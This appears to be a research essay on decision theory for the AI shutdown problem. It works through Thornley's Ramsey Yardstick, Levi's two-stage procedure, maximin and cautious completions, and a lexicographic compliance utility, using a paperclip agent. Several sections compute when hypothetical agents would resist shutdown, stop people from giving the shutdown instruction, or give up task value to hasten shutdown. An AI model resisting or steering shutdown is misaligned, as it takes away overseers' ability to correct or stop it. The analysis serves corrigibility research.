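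*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines different people's utilities as comparable when all of them can be read as amounts of one common unit. It shows that the most widely studied ways of aggregating expected-utility preferences all sum comparable utilities and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. It also argues that if we measure each household's welfare in money and add up the results, the amounts may have no common unit. So a dollar given length 1 and a dollar given length 2 may not count equally, even though both are dollars.

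In *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, Nishimura and Ok (2023) look for the complete ranking whose choices differ least, over all possible menus, from those of the incomplete preferences. Suppose the options form a finite two-dimensional grid, and the agent weakly prefers one option to another when it is at least as far along both sides. The best complete approximation then ranks options by the sum of their coordinates. This method doesn't start from units, but the sum still treats one step along either side of the grid as a unit. If the grid had finer steps for richness than for freshness, richness would count for more.

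### Fixing the units with the Ramsey Yardstick

A common way to make units comparable is to give each function's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. This works badly for trajectory lengths because an agent can usually achieve more in a longer trajectory. Suppose an agent could make at most $10 for its user in one timestep and $40 in two. A dollar would be worth 0.1 at length 1 but only 0.025 at length 2. Exploit would get $0.1+0.025=0.125$ and Invest would get $0+0.075=0.075$, so an agent maximizing the sum would choose Exploit, even though it has a 0.99 chance of lasting long enough for the investment to pay off.

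Thornley instead uses the agent's own preferences between same-length lotteries. He calls his condition the Ramsey Yardstick, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Take two lotteries $X_l$ and $Y_l$ that are certain to have length $l$, and two lotteries $X_m$ and $Y_m$ that are certain to have length $m$. The condition is that

$$u_l(X_l)-u_l(Y_l)=u_m(X_m)-u_m(Y_m)$$

exactly when the agent is indifferent between an even chance of $X_l$ or $Y_m$ and an even chance of $Y_l$ or $X_m$. If X is the better lottery at each length, the first gamble gives the agent the better result at length $l$ and the second gives it the better result at length $m$. Indifference means that the two improvements are worth the same.

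In Thornley's example, developers want a dollar to count equally at both lengths. They use two lotteries that each have an even chance of either length:

- **Early** makes $1 if the trajectory has length 1 and nothing if it has length 2.
- **Late** makes nothing if the trajectory has length 1 and $1 if it has length 2.

The developers first train the agent to choose between Early and Late at random. This shows only that the agent lacks a preference between them, which could be a preferential gap rather than indifference. So they also train it to choose any improved version of either lottery over the other, such as a version of Early that makes $2 instead of $1, and to reject any worsened version. The agent is then indifferent between Early and Late, and the units are fixed.

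Developers can choose other units. If an extra dollar at length 1 is worth as much as an extra 50 cents at length 2, an agent that adds up the utilities behaves as though length 1 were half as likely as length 2. Nau describes the same equivalence between scales and beliefs for states. The agent's actual beliefs about the lengths may be quite different, and its actions still can't change the weights. The weights can affect how useful the agent is, though. With equal units, the sum favours Invest, but it would favour Exploit if a dollar at length 1 counted for more than twice as much as a dollar at length 2.

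Thornley proves that one indifference of this kind fixes the relative units of two lengths, and that any other suitable pair of lotteries would give the same result. He assumes transitivity and a weak form of Independence: if each length is as likely under one lottery as under another, the agent is indifferent between the two lotteries exactly when it is indifferent between them after each is mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion.

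As stated, this condition conflicts with the neutral behaviour it is meant to support. Suppose we mix each of Early and Late, half and half, with a trajectory that certainly lasts one timestep and makes no money. The Early mixture then yields a dollar with probability 1/3 given length 1, and nothing given length 2. The Late mixture yields nothing given length 1 and a dollar given length 2. An agent that adds up the expected dollars at each length scores the mixtures at 1/3 and 1, so it prefers the Late mixture, although the condition requires indifference.

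We can remove the conflict by restricting the condition to third lotteries that leave the relative probabilities of the original lengths unchanged. Thornley's proofs mix in only lotteries of that kind, so they still work.

### What the yardstick leaves open

The yardstick compares differences in utility, so it can't fix utility levels. If we add 5 to every utility at length 1, the differences at that length stay the same, and so do all the preferences that the yardstick uses.

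Adding a constant to one utility can reverse maximin's choice. The following calculation uses Thornley's numbers but doesn't appear in his paper. Exploit starts with (1, 1) and Invest with (0, 3). Their worst scores are 1 and 0, so maximin picks Exploit. Adding 5 to each option's first score gives Exploit (6, 1) and Invest (5, 3). Their worst scores are now 1 and 3, so maximin picks Invest. Summing the scores favors Invest both times, by 3 to 2 and then by 8 to 7. Minimax regret also picks Invest both times, because the largest shortfalls stay at 2 for Exploit and 1 for Invest.

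A real payment that doesn't depend on the agent's choice could cause the same reversal. Suppose the user gets a $5 refund whenever shutdown comes after one timestep. The refund doesn't change how the two actions compare at any length, but it makes length 2 the worse length for both. A maximin agent that had been choosing Exploit would switch to Invest.

Adding constants to the utilities can't change how maximin ranks Allow and Resist. Allow scores exactly one more than Resist at each length, so its worst score is always one higher. Constants can change maximin's ranking of two options only when one is better at some lengths and worse at others, as Exploit is.

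More training on the agent's choices probably couldn't supply the missing levels. The agent would have to be indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one to show that a score of 5 at length 1 is as good as a score of 5 at length 2. POST rules out this indifference, because the agent still lacks a preference between trajectories of different lengths however much either is improved. Developers who want to use maximin on the length-by-length set therefore have to choose the levels themselves, for example by giving a trajectory with no paperclips the same score at every length, and they can't use the agent's preferences to check whether they chose correctly.

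## Levi's two-stage procedure

The American philosopher Isaac Levi defended a procedure with two stages. In the first, the agent keeps each option that is best according to at least one permissible utility function and discards the rest. In the second, it chooses among the remaining options by a further criterion, such as security, which favours the option with the highest worst score. The result can differ from applying maximin to every available option, because the first stage can discard the option that maximin would have picked.

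### What makes an option admissible

Levi first set out the procedure in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), for agents with unsettled probabilities. He developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and applied it to conflicting values in *Hard Choices* (1986). People often have to choose before resolving such a conflict, and Levi argues that a rational act then only has to be admissible, not optimal.

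Being unsettled is different from being unable to state one's probabilities exactly. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, describes a "strict Bayesian" as someone committed to one probability for each event, even if they can't say precisely what it is. His own agent may know its own attitudes fully and still treat several probabilities as permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes his view that it is "sometimes rational to make no determinate probability judgement".

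Levi uses four terms for options that pass some part of the procedure:

- An option is V-admissible if it is best according to at least one permissible way of evaluating the options.
- An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility according to at least one permissible pair of a probability function and a utility function. When the agent evaluates options by expected utility, the V-admissible options are exactly the E-admissible ones.
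- An option is P-admissible if it is E-admissible and does best at keeping other E-admissible options open for later.
- An option is S-admissible if it is P-admissible and has the highest security according to at least one permissible utility function.

P-admissibility matters when an agent can postpone a decision. In a one-off choice, the agent can go straight from the V-admissible options to security.

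### A compromise that fails the first stage

Suppose an agent has two utility functions and three options:

| Option | $u_1$ | $u_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Unanimity doesn't rank any two of these, so all three are undominated. Levi also counts weighted averages of permissible functions as permissible. If $u_1$ gets weight $w$ and $u_2$ gets $1-w$, the scores are

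$$A: 3w, \qquad B: 3(1-w), \qquad C: 1.2.$$

C beats A only if $w$ is below 0.4, and it beats B only if $w$ is above 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so C is never best and Levi's procedure drops it. A and B survive. Each has a worst score of 0, so they tie on security and the agent may choose either. Maximin applied directly to all three options picks C, whose worst score is 1.2.

Without B, C is best when $w$ is below 0.4 and A is best when $w$ is above 0.4. Both now pass the first stage, and C is chosen because it has the higher security level. So the agent chooses C over A when they are the only options, but when B is also available, it is permitted to choose A and not permitted to choose C.

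No single ranking could produce these choices. A ranking that put C above A would still do so after B was added, so A could not be at the top. The procedure determines what the agent may choose from each menu, but it doesn't complete the agent's preferences.

Levi accepts that an option's status depends on the menu. Economists use several conditions to test whether choices from different menus fit together, and he says which of them the first stage meets:

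- Condition α requires that an option admissible on a long menu stay admissible on any shorter menu that includes it. The first stage satisfies this.
- Condition γ requires that an option admissible on each of several menus be admissible on the menu that combines them. The first stage violates this, because C is admissible against A alone and against B alone but not against both.

Adding security as a second stage violates α too. The agent may choose A from all three options but not from A and C.

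### Why Levi rejects the compromise

People who find C reasonable may want to keep every undominated option. Levi calls them "maximalists", and he calls those who require the agent to choose C "maximiners". His case against both uses a pair of bets. The first pays $55 in one state and loses $45 in the other, and the second does the reverse. The agent can also decline to bet and get nothing. Every probability for the first state is permissible, and utility equals dollars.

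If the first state has probability $p$, the bets are worth $100p-45$ and $55-100p$. These always add up to 10, so at least one bet is worth \$5 or more. Declining is therefore never best, although it can be better than one bet or the other, depending on $p$.

Levi then changes the bets so that each wins \$45 or loses \$55. Now they are worth $100p-55$ and $45-100p$, and declining is best whenever $p$ is between 0.45 and 0.55. Unanimity leaves every pair unranked in both versions, so a maximalist allows all three options. Levi thinks this ignores relevant information, because in the first version the agent can be sure that one of the bets is worth taking, even though it can't tell which.

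Randomising gives another reason to reject C. If the agent flips a fair coin between A and B, its expected score is 1.5 on each function, which is higher than C's. Levi reports that the statistician Peter Walley used a similar point to play down the disagreement. If every random mixture of the available options is also available, the undominated options and the E-admissible ones are the same. Levi replies that such mixtures usually aren't available. If they always were, nobody could face a choice between just two options.

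### Why the set includes weighted averages

The first stage would be much stricter if it used only the original functions. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) imagines two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War. George ranks staying first, a phased withdrawal second and an immediate exit last. Tony's order is the reverse. Each assigns a utility of 1 to his favourite option and 0 to his least favourite.

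If only George's and Tony's own functions are permissible, the first stage drops phased withdrawal even if both men score it at 0.99, because neither ranks it best. If weighted averages are also permissible, phased withdrawal passes the first stage when both score it at 0.5 or more, since an equal weighting gives each of the other two policies exactly 0.5. If both score it below 0.5, no weighting makes it best, and Levi calls such an option "second worst". C is also second worst, because 1.2 is only 0.4 of the way from 0 to 3.

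Levi finds it attractive that a compromise should be accepted or rejected depending on whether it is second worst. He also argues that an average of the two men's functions preserves every comparison on which they agree, including comparisons between lotteries over the policies. Nothing they agree on gives them grounds to rule out the average, so an open-minded group should allow it.

A set that contains every weighted average of its members is convex. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish objected to requiring convexity. They proved in 1989 that if two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no real average of their expected utilities preserves everything they agree on.

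Levi grants the theorem but denies that it affects his requirement. He asks for a convex set of probabilities and a separate convex set of utilities, and he lets the agent pair any member of one with any member of the other. George and Tony would then start with four expected utility functions rather than two, since George's probabilities could go with Tony's utilities and Tony's probabilities with George's utilities. The resulting set of expected utility functions needn't be convex.

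This reply assumes that we can separate an agent's beliefs from its values, which Seidenfeld and his colleagues dispute. Levi concedes that the matter is hard to settle without begging the question. Both sides still agree that an agent should choose only options that are best according to some permissible function.

Including averages can change what a shutdown agent chooses when it uses the length-by-length set. Suppose A yields \$3 if shutdown comes after one timestep and nothing if it comes after two, while B does the reverse. A third plan yields \$2.90 at either length. It is not best at any one length, so the agent would discard it if the set left out averages. If the set includes them, the agent keeps the plan and then chooses it on grounds of security.

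### Choosing without preferring

Levi doesn't think an agent that chooses C over A for security has judged C to be better. The agent hasn't ruled out either option, so it uses security to choose between them. For Levi, choosing an E-admissible option commits the agent only to the claim that the option is best on some permissible evaluation.

He used this idea to defend common choices in two puzzles. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet \$100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, because the first suggests that black is less likely than red and the second suggests that it is more likely.

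Suppose instead that every probability of black from 0 to 2/3 is permissible. The expected winnings are then as follows:

| Bet | Lowest expected winnings | Highest expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

In each choice, each bet is best under some permissible probability. If the agent measures security by lowest expected winnings, it picks red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second, as many people do.

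Maurice Allais's puzzle involves known probabilities, so the indeterminacy has to be in the utility of money. The first choice is between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with a 0.10 chance of \$5 million, a 0.89 chance of \$1 million and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The second is between a 0.11 chance of \$1 million and a 0.10 chance of \$5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of \$5 million in the second.

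Let winning nothing have utility 0, \$5 million have utility 1, and \$1 million have utility $x$. In both choices, the expected utility of the option listed first exceeds that of the other by $0.11x-0.10$, so the first option is better if $x$ is above about 0.91 and worse if $x$ is below that. No single value of $x$ therefore makes the common choice strictly better both times. If values on both sides of 0.91 are permissible, all the options are admissible, and the agent then compares them by security, meaning their worst outcomes. In the first choice, the certain million has the better worst outcome. In the second, either option might leave the agent with nothing, so security doesn't separate them and the agent can go by the size of the prize.

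Levi's distinction between choosing and preferring conflicts with Thornley's definition of preference, under which an agent that always chooses C over A prefers C, whatever its reasons. Levi's usage may be better for describing deliberation, but a shutdown test must concern what the agent does. If security makes an agent take the long trajectory every time, the fact that it considers the short one admissible doesn't help the people trying to shut it down.

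### Giving up ordering or giving up independence

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, explains why many theorists respond to the two puzzles by giving up the Independence axiom, as Kahneman and Tversky did in prospect theory. If choices reveal preferences, the choices people commonly make in these puzzles violate Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to Independence. Levi instead gives up ordering, the requirement that an agent rank all its options.

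Seidenfeld argues that it is better to give up an ordering, as Levi does, than to give up Independence, because agents that keep an ordering but violate Independence become incoherent in sequences of decisions. The options A and B show how this can happen. A maximin agent ranks them equally, because both have a worst score of 0. Suppose a fair coin will give it A on heads and B on tails. The flip has expected scores of (1.5, 1.5), so the plan has a worst score of 1.5. If we replace B with A, the agent gets A either way and the worst score falls to 0, even though the agent considers A and B equally good.

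E-admissibility avoids this problem. The agent allows both A and B but doesn't consider them equally good, so it has no reason to think it can swap them freely. In 2004 Seidenfeld drew the same contrast between E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin, which picks the option with the highest minimum expected utility over a set of probabilities. Gamma-maximin ranks all options but violates Independence, while E-admissibility gives no ranking.

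This comparison supports Levi's first stage more than the whole procedure. If the second stage is security, the agent makes the common choices in Ellsberg's puzzle, which have the pattern that the sure-thing principle forbids. Levi can say that these choices don't express preferences, so the agent's preferences still satisfy the principle. But whether an agent loses money depends on its choices rather than its preferences, so a sequence of choices might still leave it with a loss.

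*What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* describes Levi's theory as relaxing "at least ordering". The paper criticises the economist Peter Hammond's argument for the standard axioms and replaces it with one based on sure losses over time. It turns to Seidenfeld's argument because some people deny that such losses matter.

### Allow and Resist

On the length-by-length set, Allow scores (1, 3) and Resist scores (0, 2). We can apply Levi's procedure to these scores, although they are not expected utilities of the kind he had in mind. If length 1 gets weight $w$ and length 2 gets $1-w$, Allow scores $3-2w$ and Resist scores $2-2w$. Allow scores one point higher at every weight, so the first stage removes Resist.

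Resist stays eliminated when more options are added. An option that is worse than another at every length is worse on every weighted average, so it can't be best while the other is available. The second criterion applies only to options that are best on some weighted average, so even a criterion that favoured long trajectories couldn't select Resist.

The protection is weaker if resisting lowers the score at only one length. Suppose Resist scores (1, 2). When all the weight is on length 1, the two options tie at 1, so both pass the first stage. Security doesn't break the tie, because both have a worst score of 1. An agent that then chose at random would fail the cost test. Developers can prevent this by requiring every length to have some positive weight, so that Allow always scores higher.

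The coin flip between A and B raises another problem. Suppose A, B and C are plans, and their earlier scores now represent the number of paperclips made at each length. The plans lead to length 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively, and otherwise to length 2. The first stage eliminates C, and A and B tie on security, so the agent picks one of them at random.

Overall, this gives each length a probability of 0.5, as C does. But A yields its three paperclips only at length 1 and B only at length 2, and each rarely reaches that length. Given length 1, the chance that the agent picked A is only 0.1, so it expects 0.3 paperclips. The same holds for B given length 2. C would have yielded 1.2 at either length.

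With ordinary expected utilities, flipping a coin between A and B beats C on both utility functions, which helps to justify dropping C. Here the coin flip does worse than C at both lengths, so that justification fails. An agent that adds up the scores has the same problem, because A and B each total 3 while C totals 2.4. The problem arises because neutral agents violate Independence, not because of anything specific to Levi's procedure.

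On the bonus set, the first stage doesn't remove Resist. The set is already convex, since averaging a bonus of 2 with a bonus of 6 gives the function whose bonus is 4. Allow is best when the bonus is below −0.75 and Resist when it is above, so both survive and the second criterion decides. The agent resists if that criterion is the expected number of paperclips, and allows shutdown if it is the lowest probability of reaching length 2.

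The same is true of a choice between a single short trajectory and a single long one. Both are admissible on the bonus set, however many paperclips each contains. If the second criterion is the number of paperclips, the agent always chooses a long trajectory with three paperclips over a short trajectory with one. On Thornley's definition, it prefers the long trajectory, so it fails the gap test.

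### Putting compliance before the task

A different two-step approach makes obeying the shutdown instruction the first thing that the agent compares. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe each option as a pair $[a,x]$. Here $a$ is 1 if the robot shuts down and 0 if it doesn't, and $x$ is what it does for its task. A person's instruction $a^*$ is likewise 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "carry on". They set three requirements:

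- If the instruction is to shut down, the robot never blocks the shutdown.
- If the instruction is to carry on, the robot never causes a shutdown.
- The robot's preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and its preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown.

Under standard assumptions, the third requirement means utility is the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. Benavoli and colleagues show that the other two requirements can then hold only if the shutdown part depends on the instruction. One solution is to add a bonus $\gamma$ whenever the robot complies, making its utility $\nu_2(x)+\gamma$ if $a=a^*$ and $\nu_2(x)$ otherwise.

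The bonus has to exceed the most the robot could gain on its task by disobeying. If that is 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But a robot with five such tasks could gain 50, and no finite bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because the robot could no longer compare one way of complying with another.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility. The robot compares options first by whether they comply with the instruction, and by how well they do the task only if they tie. After an instruction to shut down, it would rather comply and make no paperclips than resist and make a million. If both options comply, it takes the one with more paperclips.

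A lexicographic utility settles in advance that complying is better than resisting, and it ranks every pair of options if the robot has a single utility function for its task. Levi's procedure gives compliance no such priority. Its first stage keeps every option that is best on some permissible utility function, and on the bonus set those options include resisting.

This robot is designed to prefer shutting down when told to and carrying on when told to, so it isn't neutral about shutdown and fails the gap test. If it applies the same priority to expected values, it also fails the cost test, because it would give up any number of paperclips for a slightly higher probability of complying. Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a rule against killing. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a robot that put this rule above everything else might refuse to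 drive out for coffee. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle, because its meaning is relatively clear and people can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off.

The larger gap is that they take the instruction as given. Complying earns the same score on the first comparison whether the instruction is to shut down or to carry on. If the robot could influence which instruction it gets, and compared the results by this utility, the task would break the tie, so a robot that can make more paperclips by carrying on would have a reason to stop people from telling it to shut down. Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem rules this out by requiring that agents not try to prevent or cause the button press.

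Benavoli and colleagues point out that lexicographic rankings are compatible with incomplete preferences. A robot could put compliance first and use Levi's procedure for whatever its task leaves unranked. They leave implementing the lexicographic part to future work.

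## Ranking options by their worst utility

Applied to a utility set $U$, maximin picks the lottery $p$ with the highest value of

$$V(p)=\min_{u\in U}\mathrm{EU}_u(p).$$

Every option gets a single number, so the ranking is complete. In the ice cream shop, mint choc chip scores 4, plain mint 3 and pistachio 2. A customer who adopts maximin therefore ranks pistachio last, although they previously had no preference between it and either mint flavour.

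### From unknown states to unsettled tastes

Abraham Wald's maximin rule compares what an option yields in different states of the world. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates it with an investor who has no idea how likely each of three economic scenarios is.

| Stock | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
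| 2 | 49 | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 22 | 76 | 25 | 22 |
| 5 | 35 | 20 | 23 | 20 |

Maximin picks stock 1. Stock 4 pays three times as much in the second scenario and slightly more in the third, but its worst payoff is one point lower.

In *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler describe an agent with one utility function and a set of probability distributions over states. The agent values an option by its lowest expected utility across the set, rather than by its utility in the worst state. If the set contains every distribution, this is Wald's rule, because for each option some distribution assigns probability 1 to that option's worst state.

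In *Maxmin under risk*, Maccheroni (2002) models an agent who knows the probabilities but is unsure how good the outcomes are. The agent considers each lottery's expected utility under many utility functions and ranks lotteries by the lowest. Maccheroni gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a complete ranking of lotteries to have this form.

His rankings are convex, meaning a mixture of two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either. Maximin values the coin flip between pistachio and mint choc chip at 4.5, its expected freshness, which is more than it gives either flavour alone. Cerreia-Vioglio's *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space* (2009) explains this as hedging by someone unsure of their own tastes. An ordinary expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin flip to both of its possible outcomes.

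### What forces the worst-case ranking

Ranking options by their worst case is one of many ways to fill preference gaps. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) derives this rule from conditions on how a complete ranking should relate to the incomplete one it extends. The paper calls a preference "objectively rational" if the agent can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively rational" if nobody can convince the agent that it is wrong. Objective preferences may have gaps, which subjective preferences must fill because the agent eventually has to choose.

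Two conditions connect the objective and subjective rankings. The second refers to constant acts, which yield the same thing in every state of the world.

- **Consistency:** whenever the agent objectively finds one act at least as good as another, it does so subjectively too.
- **Caution:** unless the agent objectively finds an uncertain act at least as good as a constant act, it subjectively finds the constant act at least as good.

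Gilboa and colleagues also assume fairly standard axioms for each ranking, and prove that one utility function and one set of beliefs then represent both. The objective ranking places one option above another only when all the beliefs agree, while the subjective ranking compares options by their lowest expected utility across those beliefs. *Objective rationality* (2016) attributes the shared utility function to Consistency and the shared set of beliefs to Caution.

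Ellsberg's urn shows how the argument works. Suppose utility equals dollars. The bet on "red or yellow" has expected winnings between \$33.33 and \$100, depending on the belief. If the alternative is a certain \$40, some beliefs make the bet worth less, so the agent has no objective grounds for taking it and, by Caution, favours the \$40. If the alternative is a certain \$30, the bet is worth more under every belief, so the agent favours the bet by Consistency. The same reasoning applies to any other sure amount, and the dividing line is \$33.33, the bet's lowest expected value.

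Caution allows the agent to treat the bet and the \$40 as equally good. Gilboa and colleagues also consider a stronger condition, Default to Certainty, which requires the agent to strictly prefer the \$40. With this condition, the subjective ranking only has to be complete, transitive and continuous for the maximin formula to follow.

The worst-case rule depends mainly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues call much more demanding than Consistency. They acknowledge that many people find the rule unreasonable. Without Caution, an agent that satisfies Consistency and the other maximin axioms can apply the rule to a smaller set of beliefs, or even to a single belief. Other theorists weigh the worst case against the best. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen, 2024) traces this idea back at least to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951.

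The theorem's consistency condition preserves only weak preferences, which matters for shutdown. If the agent objectively prefers one act to another, the maximin ranking may still make them tie. The agent then loses a preference it already had, so the ranking is not, strictly speaking, a completion.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's objective ranking of constant acts is complete. The agent can therefore compare any two certain outcomes, and gaps in its objective preferences come only from uncertainty about the state of the world. An agent that satisfies POST violates this assumption, because it has no preference between a certain short trajectory and a certain long one.

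### Comparing sure amounts instead of scores

Maximin's choice, as the ice cream scores showed, can depend on how each function is scaled. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid this for lotteries over money by comparing certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent under a utility function $v$ is the sure amount that $v$ scores exactly as high as the lottery. The agent values the lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent,

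$$V(p)=\inf_{v\in W} v^{-1}\big(\mathrm{EU}_v(p)\big),$$

where $W$ is the utility set and every function in it increases with money. Suppose you think an even chance of \$10,000 or nothing is worth somewhere between \$3,500 and \$4,500. If you are cautious in this sense, you will pay at most \$3,500 for it.

Multiplying a utility function by ten or adding a constant to it doesn't change the certainty equivalent, because the scores of the lottery and the sure amount change in the same way. In Cerreia-Vioglio's earlier paper, using certainty equivalents puts all the functions into "the same units of account".

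The 2015 paper applies the rule to a version of Allais's puzzle with two utility functions, $u_1(x)=-e^{-0.0002x}$ and $u_2(x)=x^{0.8}$. Filling in the values that the paper leaves out gives this table of certainty equivalents:

| Lottery | Under $u_1$ | Under $u_2$ | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: \$3,000 for certain | \$3,000 | \$3,000 | \$3,000 |
| B: 0.8 chance of \$4,000 | \$2,904 | \$3,026 | \$2,904 |
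| C: 0.25 chance of \$3,000 | \$598 | \$530 | \$530 |
| D: 0.2 chance of \$4,000 | \$583 | \$535 | \$535 |

The functions disagree about A and B and about C and D, so unanimity ranks neither pair. The cautious rule picks A and D. Expected utility theory rules out this combination, because C and D are A and B with a quarter of the chance of winning. But when Kahneman and Tversky put both choices to 95 people, more than half picked A and D.

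Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors also prove a completion theorem. Suppose an agent's incomplete preferences over money lotteries satisfy the usual axioms and it always prefers more money for certain to less. Those preferences then have exactly one cautious completion, meaning one that favours the sure amount whenever the original preferences don't support the lottery. They summarise this rule as "when in doubt, go with certainty." The completion ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalents across the same set of utilities that represents the incomplete preferences.

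An observer who sees only the resulting choices can't tell whether the agent once had gaps in its preferences or always had complete preferences of this form.

*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) describes cautious rankings as the least risk-averse rankings that are at least as risk-averse as every member of the set. On this description, the cautious rule is less extreme than it first appears, because it adds only as much risk aversion as it needs to meet that condition.

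All this depends on the functions agreeing about sure amounts of money. In Maccheroni's model, the functions need not agree about sure outcomes, so even a sure outcome can have several scores. One of his axioms requires that mixing two lotteries with the best outcome never changes how they compare. This holds if every function gives the best outcome the same score. In his 2009 paper, Cerreia-Vioglio picks an arbitrary outcome and scales every function to give it a score of 1. For the paperclip agent, the choice of which outcome gets the same score from every function determines whether it resists shutdown.

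### Maximin on the bonus set

The shutdown calculations from here on start from Thornley's Allow and Resist but are new: neither he nor the economists made them.

Suppose the agent can make at most nine paperclips in any trajectory. A bonus set with $d$ between −10 and 10 is then wide enough to satisfy POST. If the bonus goes to trajectories of length 2, Allow scores $1.2+0.1d$ and Resist scores $1.8+0.9d$. Both scores are lowest at $d=-10$, where Allow gets 0.2 and Resist gets −7.2, so the agent allows shutdown.

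It does so for a bad reason. The lowest score of every lottery comes from the same function, the one that deducts ten paperclips from any long trajectory. The agent therefore behaves like an ordinary expected utility maximiser that dislikes long trajectories. Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors note that, in their own model, the most risk-averse function similarly determines all the choices if every function has constant relative risk aversion.

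This agent will give up paperclips to be shut down earlier. Suppose it can also choose Hasten, which leads to length 1 with probability 0.99, making 0.5 paperclips on average, and to length 2 with probability 0.01, making 2.5 on average. Hasten makes half a paperclip less than Allow at either length, but its lowest score is $0.99\cdot 0.5+0.01\,(2.5-10)=0.42$, which is higher than Allow's 0.2. The agent therefore chooses Hasten and fails the cost test by seeking shutdown.

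Subtracting $d$ from each function in the same set moves the bonus to the shorter length, leaving $c(t)$ for long trajectories and $c(t)-d$ for short ones. Each function changes only by a constant, so unanimity gives the same preferences. But Allow's score is now $1.2-0.9d$ and Resist's is $1.8-0.1d$. Both are lowest at $d=10$, where Allow gets −7.8 and Resist gets 0.8, so the agent resists shutdown.

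Both versions also fail the gap test. With the bonus on length 2, the agent chooses a short trajectory with no paperclips (scored 0) over a long one with nine (scored −1). With the bonus on length 1, it chooses a long trajectory with no paperclips over a short one with nine.

### Choosing a benchmark repeats the problem

Certainty equivalents don't depend on constants, but they don't help here because the paperclip agent has no benchmark to use in place of money. Each sure outcome is a trajectory with some length, and the utility functions rank trajectories of different lengths differently.

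Suppose we measure each lottery by the number of paperclips, possibly negative, that would make a guaranteed short trajectory equally good. Under $u_d$, a short trajectory with $x$ paperclips scores $x$, so a lottery's certainty equivalent is its score, and the lowest values are again 0.2 for Allow and −7.2 for Resist. If we use long trajectories instead, we subtract $d$ from each score, and the lowest values become −7.8 for Allow and 0.8 for Resist. "When in doubt, go with certainty" therefore means going with guaranteed early shutdown if we measure by short trajectories, and with guaranteed survival to length 2 if we measure by long ones.

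The agent can't default to both short and long trajectories. It doesn't rank any short trajectory against any long one, so the cautious rule would make each at least as good as the other, and every short trajectory would tie with every long one. By transitivity, all the short trajectories would then tie with one another, and the agent would no longer prefer more paperclips to fewer.

*Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) covers the analogous case where an agent receives several goods. It defines the worst-case certainty equivalent as the boundary of a set of bundles rather than a single number. Reducing that boundary to a number requires choosing a good, or a mix of goods, as the unit of measurement.

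What about a mixed benchmark? Let the benchmark be a lottery that lasts two timesteps with probability $q$ and yields $x$ paperclips at either length. Under $u_d$ it scores $x+qd$. Write $m(X)$ for a lottery's expected number of paperclips and $P_2(X)$ for its probability of length 2. The lottery matches the benchmark when $x=m(X)+(P_2(X)-q)\,d$, and the lowest such value is

$$m(X)-10\,\lvert P_2(X)-q\rvert.$$

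The agent deducts up to ten paperclips if a lottery's chance of length 2 differs from the benchmark's. The table adds an option called Even, which makes each length equally likely and yields no paperclips at length 1 and two at length 2.

| Option | Totals at lengths 1 and 2 | Chance of length 2 | Short benchmark ($q=0$) | Mixed benchmark ($q=0.5$) | Long benchmark ($q=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
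| Allow | 1, 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −2.8 | −7.8 |
| Hasten | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.01 | **0.42** | −4.38 | −9.38 |
| Even | 0, 2 | 0.5 | −4 | **1** | −4 |
| Resist | 0, 2 | 0.9 | −7.2 | −2.2 | **0.8** |

Allow yields more paperclips than every other option at both lengths, but the agent never chooses it. The agent instead gives up paperclips to get early shutdown, late shutdown or an even chance of each, depending on the benchmark.

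Developers could set $q$ to the chance of length 2 if the agent doesn't interfere. With $q=0.1$, Allow scores 1.2 and beats the other three. The agent then never gives up paperclips to move this chance away from the default, because the deduction outweighs any gain in paperclips from the change in length. But it would give up paperclips to move the chance back towards the default. Suppose Allow is unavailable, and the agent has to choose between Even and an option with a 0.9 chance of length 2 that makes one paperclip at length 1 and three at length 2. Even scores −3 and the other option −5.2, so the agent chooses Even, giving up a paperclip at either length to bring the chance of length 2 closer to 0.1. Developers would also need to say what counts as not interfering, and to update $q$ for every new situation.

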